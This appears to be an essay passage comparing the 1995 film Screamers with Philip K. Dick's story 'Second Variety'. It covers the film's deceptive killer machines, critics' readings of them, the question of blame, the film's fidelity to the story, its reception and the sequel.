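Cowan, writing in the Canadian film magazine *Take One* in 1996, finds the contest between a trade union and a corporation rather forced and doubts that anyone can imagine a future in which unions raise their own armies. Bitel thinks the politics changed meaning while the script went unproduced. A film made in 1981 might have seemed to predict the British miners' strike of 1984–85, but by 1995 the strike and the Cold War were over, and the NEB looked more like the "New World Order" of the first President Bush. Gizmodo describes the shift as one from Cold War paranoia to the anxiety that preceded the year 2000, though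 this description fits the film's date better than its plot.

The film's other big change to the war is that both sides lie about peace. In the story, the Soviet request for a meeting is genuine. In the film, an NEB soldier dies carrying an offer of truce talks, much as the Russian runner does in the story. Hendricksson reports the offer, but his superiors on Earth tell him to ignore it because peace negotiations are already under way. Private Jefferson, the only survivor of a transport crash, then tells him that the war is still going on. At the NEB's command centre, Hendricksson learns that the enemy's offer was false too. He has long suspected that both sides have abandoned their armies on the planet.

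The officers are therefore already deceiving their own soldiers before Hendricksson meets his first disguised machine. The review site Moria complains that viewers never find out whether the screamers or the humans faked the message. Martin, in *Screamers*, notices that because Hendricksson's orders arrive as a hologram, the commander he sees may no longer exist, and somebody else may be controlling the commander's image. Dick's Hendricks faces the same problem when a voice on the radio tells him it is Scott.

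### Heartbeats and tabs

The film's machines are officially called Autonomous Mobile Swords, "autonomous" because nobody steers them. Soldiers call them screamers because of the high-pitched noise they make. The basic model is a small disc with saw blades that travels under the sand and leaps out at its victims.

In the film, the screamers detect people by heartbeat instead of warmth, and the Alliance's tabs change to match. Dick's tabs disable the machines with radiation, whereas the film's hide the wearer by disguising his heartbeat. They would therefore fail against any machine that could see well enough. The first new type that attacks Hendricksson's party ignores the tabs, and it wouldn't need a lead lining to do so.

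Erickson describes the tab as a transmitter that identifies the wearer as a friend. That would affect how we judge the machines, because a screamer that attacked someone wearing a tab would be breaking a rule about whom to kill. If the tab only hides a heartbeat, there is no such rule, and the new model is just better at finding people. In that case, the Alliance, like the UN, never programmed its weapon to spare anyone.

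### Who is number two?

The film keeps the idea of numbered types but changes what most of the numbers mean.

| Number | In the story | In the film |
|---|---|---|
| One | The Wounded Soldier | A small skeletal machine that doesn't pass for human |
| Two | Tasso | Becker, an NEB soldier |
| Three | David | David |
| Beyond three | Klaus, number four | Jessica, a more humanlike model |

Becker corresponds to Klaus. He and another soldier, Ross, survive from the NEB's forces, along with a black marketeer named Jessica. Becker becomes convinced that Ross is a screamer and kills him, but Ross was human. Later, after an explosion, Becker appears to be injured. When Jefferson runs to help, Becker kills him and reveals himself as type two. Becker seems to combine Klaus with the Wounded Soldier.

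In the story, Hendricks is wrong to think that Klaus is the Second Variety. In the film, Hendricksson is right to conclude the same about Becker, but he is no safer, because there is another model he doesn't know about. He keeps looking, and when only he and Jessica are left, he cuts her hand and is relieved to see blood.

Nobody in Dick's cellar tries this test, and in the film it fails because Jessica can bleed. Erickson still thinks the film handles suspicion poorly. He argues that once anyone can build a robot that passes for human, the soldiers should check every stranger before doing anything else, but they assume people are human until the next surprise. Hendricksson's test supports this complaint, since he doesn't try it until he has only one companion left.

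Cowan objects to the disguises on political grounds. The screamers look like abandoned children, wounded men and crying women, whom he calls "liberal" icons of distress, and the heroes blow them apart with very large guns once they discover the trick. He sees this as punishing compassion. But the child and the wounded man come from Dick's story, so Cowan's objection would apply there too, unless he objects mainly to the guns. His reading also fits poorly with Jessica, who doesn't take advantage of Hendricksson when he kindly offers her his seat on the ship.

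### Do the screamers evolve?

Writers describe the film in terms taken from biology. According to FilmAffinity's synopsis, the weapon "has continued to evolve without any human guidance". Cowan calls David a mutation. Vincent (1996), in *Too Much Talk, Too Many Rules*, writes that the machines are "reproducing, or mutating". Bitel calls the fight for survival Darwinian.

None of this shows that natural selection produces the new types. Erickson says hidden underground factories maintain the screamers and multiply their numbers, which explains the copies but not the new designs. The film guide entry *Screamers 1996* complains that Duguay gives no indication of how the machines mutate and breed. Martin finds it pleasantly mind-boggling that buzzsaws have turned themselves into people who feel and deceive, so he regrets that the camera never goes below ground.

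Dick's story leaves the same gap, but the film adds a clue. At the NEB's command centre, Hendricksson sees a type one downloading information from the enemy's main computer. Nowhere in the story is a machine so plainly collecting information. The film doesn't show the information reaching a factory or changing a design, but collecting it makes more sense as part of directed design than of blind variation.

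Type one also fills part of the gap between the earliest machines and the human disguises. One argument against natural selection in the story is that a half-finished David would be useless. The skeletal type one is more advanced than a flying saw, and it is useful even though it doesn't pass for human, because tabs don't stop it. But it looks more like a small dinosaur than an unfinished boy. It shows that intermediate machines could be useful, but not how any of them would lead to a human face.

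The FilmAffinity synopsis goes further than Dick by saying that the screamers, whose single purpose was to destroy enemy life, "devised a new mission: to obliterate all life." If they already attack anyone without a tab, as Dick's claws do, they hardly need a new mission. And if a machine can replace its purpose, the new one need not be worse.

### What Jessica's choice means

Hendricksson and Jessica reach an emergency shuttle with a single seat, and he offers it to her. A second Jessica then walks up, and he realises that his companion is a machine. He expects to die, but the first Jessica shields him and fights her double, who wounds her fatally. The shuttle's engines destroy the second Jessica. The first Jessica tells Hendricksson that she loves him before she dies, and he leaves for Earth.

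Watching two screamers fight, Hendricksson remarks, "You're coming up in the world. You know how to kill each other now." This is the film's version of the last line of Dick's story, in which Hendricks sees no such fight and infers the conflict between the machines from a bomb.

A machine that attacks another machine may still be a weapon with one purpose. Becker helps to expose David, as Klaus does in the story, and so earns the trust of people he can kill later. Gaining that trust could explain why screamers kill their own kind and give each other away, which Moria counts among the film's plot holes.

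Jessica's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the aim of getting a machine to Earth, since she could have accepted the seat herself. Rivalry between the two Jessicas for the shuttle does not explain it either, because the first would then have no reason to give it up to a man. The most natural explanation is that she has become attached to him, as her last words indicate. TV Tropes classifies her under "Becoming the Mask", its name for a pretence that turns real.

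This weakens the idea of a weapon with one purpose, but it also suggests how that purpose might fail. To live among people for weeks, a machine has to respond to them much as a person would, and its designer can't be sure that all of those responses will stay pretended. Whoever designed Jessica has then lost control of her much as the Alliance lost control of the screamers. Both wanted a better weapon and gave it abilities that let it do something else.

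She is limited evidence about other screamers, because she is the only one who protects a human being. The bunker full of Davids don't, and the second Jessica, apparently the same model, behaves like an ordinary weapon. If the first Jessica differs because of the time she has spent with Hendricksson, attachment is something a particular machine may acquire, and people couldn't count on it in the next one.

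### A teddy bear on the shuttle

Hendricksson takes along the teddy bear that belonged to the first David. In the last shot, it begins to move.

The film's ending preserves a little of Dick's, in which a machine is also travelling toward people who don't expect it. But the responsibility is different, because Hendricks realises before he dies that he has helped Tasso reach the moon, whereas Hendricksson doesn't know what he has on board. Taking the toy is remarkably careless, since he knows it came from a machine, but he doesn't betray anybody's secrets by doing so.

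The film's hero also fares better in other ways. He escapes, his last companion loves him, and his decision to trust her saves his life. The story's reader has to reinterpret every kind thing Tasso did, whereas Jessica's love lets viewers go on believing most of what they saw. The bear restores some of the threat, but the hero is still spared the shame of having trusted the wrong companion.

### Who is to blame?

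*Screamers* spreads the blame more widely than the story, where most of it belongs to the UN. In the film, Alliance scientists build the weapon, but the NEB's greed and bombing drive them to it, and leaders on both sides leave their troops to face the consequences. Erickson describes the soldiers as pawns in a clash of corporate interests.

The Spokesman-Review's reviewer puts some of the blame back on the hero, writing that Hendricksson faces war machines he "had helped to create" and that Weller plays him as a man confronting his misdeeds. Other descriptions credit the scientists with creating the machines, so his part may have been small. Still, he bears more responsibility than Hendricks, who only wishes that nobody had invented the claws.

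The film never quite settles whether the company or the rebels are to blame for the screamers. Cowan notices that it opens with an epigraph, "Every revolution eats its own children," which seems to blame the miners, whose own rebellion produced the weapon now killing them. But the story of the strike suggests the NEB is at fault, since the miners would not have needed screamers if it had stopped mining when they fell ill.

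These changes make the warning easier to accept, because a viewer can believe that decent leaders would have prevented the disaster. Dick's story gives less support for that belief. No corporation deceives the soldiers into using the claws, and the general on the moon does nothing worse than approve a meeting, so better leaders facing the same defeat might also have built the claws.

The film is clearer, however, about how a weapon outlasts its war. The miners' dispute has moved on, and according to Jefferson the fighting has spread to another planet with the same valuable material, but the screamers keep killing on Sirius 6B. Erickson compares them to the land mines that still kill children in old war zones, though he thinks the film touches on this fear but spends most of its time on men with guns.

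### How faithful is it?

Jason P. Vest argues in *Future Imperfect: Philip K. Dick at the Movies* (2007) that *Screamers* is more faithful than most films based on Dick's work. The book's PopMatters reviewer writes that Vest considers acting and direction but ultimately judges each film by how well it matches Dick's vision. By that standard, Vest finds *Screamers* worth seeing for its "serious themes and political story line". The reviewer thinks the film is a dud and worries that Vest will send unsuspecting readers to rent it.

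Other writers agree with Vest that the film is faithful. SF Encyclopedia calls it the most authentic Dick film up to that time in tone and theme, partly because it is the least glossy. O'Brien makes a similar claim in the title of *The most confusing Philip K. Dick movie ever is also the most faithful*. Moria says the only substantial change is the setting, but its reviewer wrongly places Dick's story on the moon, so its comparison is doubtful. The student newspaper Daily Bruin (1996) disagrees, finding only a "minor resemblance" to the story and a closer one to *The Thing*, *Aliens* and *The Terminator*, which it sees as the film's nearer ancestors.

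Vest is right about the order of events, since the film keeps the dead messenger, the boy, the needless killing of a human soldier, the overrun bunker and the one-seat ship in the same sequence. He is less convincing about the ending. In Dick's story, Tasso apparently only pretends to care about Hendricks, but in the film the pretence becomes real.

This may bring the film closer to Dick's other work. In his note on "Human Is", Dick defined being human by kindness. Jessica gives up her life for someone else, so by that definition she has a better claim to be human than the officials who abandoned the planet. Weller said in a 2019 interview that the filmmakers had changed the circumstances but kept the story's feel and theme. He is not a neutral judge, but his remark fits Dick's work in general, though it fits "Second Variety" less well.

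### What the reviewers thought

Most critics disliked the film, and in a later count 29% of 34 reviews were favourable. Vincent gave it two stars in *The Virginian-Pilot*. He liked some of the sets but complained that the film was almost over by the time it had explained its rules. Barra, in a California weekly, admired the care put into the elaborate explanation of the war but admitted that most of it was lost on him. Dick had explained his war in a few paragraphs, and it was one his readers could easily imagine.

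In his review, *Screamers*, Rosenbaum (1996) praised the film's art direction and found Weller and Rubin interesting, but thought Duguay had little idea how to direct action. He recognised Dick's usual paranoia about who is a friend and who is a killer machine, but called the results "oddly unaffecting". Martin was harsher and preferred an average episode of *The X-Files*.

The favourable reviewers liked Duguay's directing. The Spokesman-Review described him as confident, with a secure grasp of character, and called the film "probably too prophetic for comfort". AFI Fest's *Screamers* quotes Brendan Kelly of *Variety*, who praised Duguay's assured touch and the eerie sets. Both reviewers thought Weller was perfect or nearly perfect for the part.

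Critics often complained that the film imitated better ones. Rosenbaum heard echoes of *Dune* and all three *Alien* films, and the *Daily Bruin* joked that the filmmakers, like their robots, could only mimic a classic. Bitel points out that the long delay in making the film is partly responsible. O'Bannon finished his script before *The Terminator* or *Aliens* existed, so a film made promptly might have influenced them. By 1996, however, viewers had already seen many characters turn out to be androids.

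### Screamers: The Hunting

Tejada-Flores also wrote a sequel, *Screamers: The Hunting*, directed by Sheldon Wilson and released straight to DVD in 2009. In it, Hendricksson has let his shuttle burn up as it entered the Earth's atmosphere, apparently to stop the bear. Years later, his daughter joins a rescue team that answers a distress signal from Sirius 6B. The team finds a dormant screamer factory, where the machines have been using parts of their victims as raw material. Dick never explained why the claws carry bodies away, and this is one possible reason. A soldier then recharges a screamer to copy its plans and accidentally restarts the factory. The newest machines are hybrids of screamer and human being, and one of them can turn a person into another hybrid by attacking him. In the last scene the daughter is pregnant by a hybrid, and a claw emerges from the hand of the foetus. SF Encyclopedia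 reasonably finds the plot sillier than the first film's. But the hybrids are the first screamers that can produce new ones without a factory, so natural selection among individual machines, which is impossible in "Second Variety", could begin.
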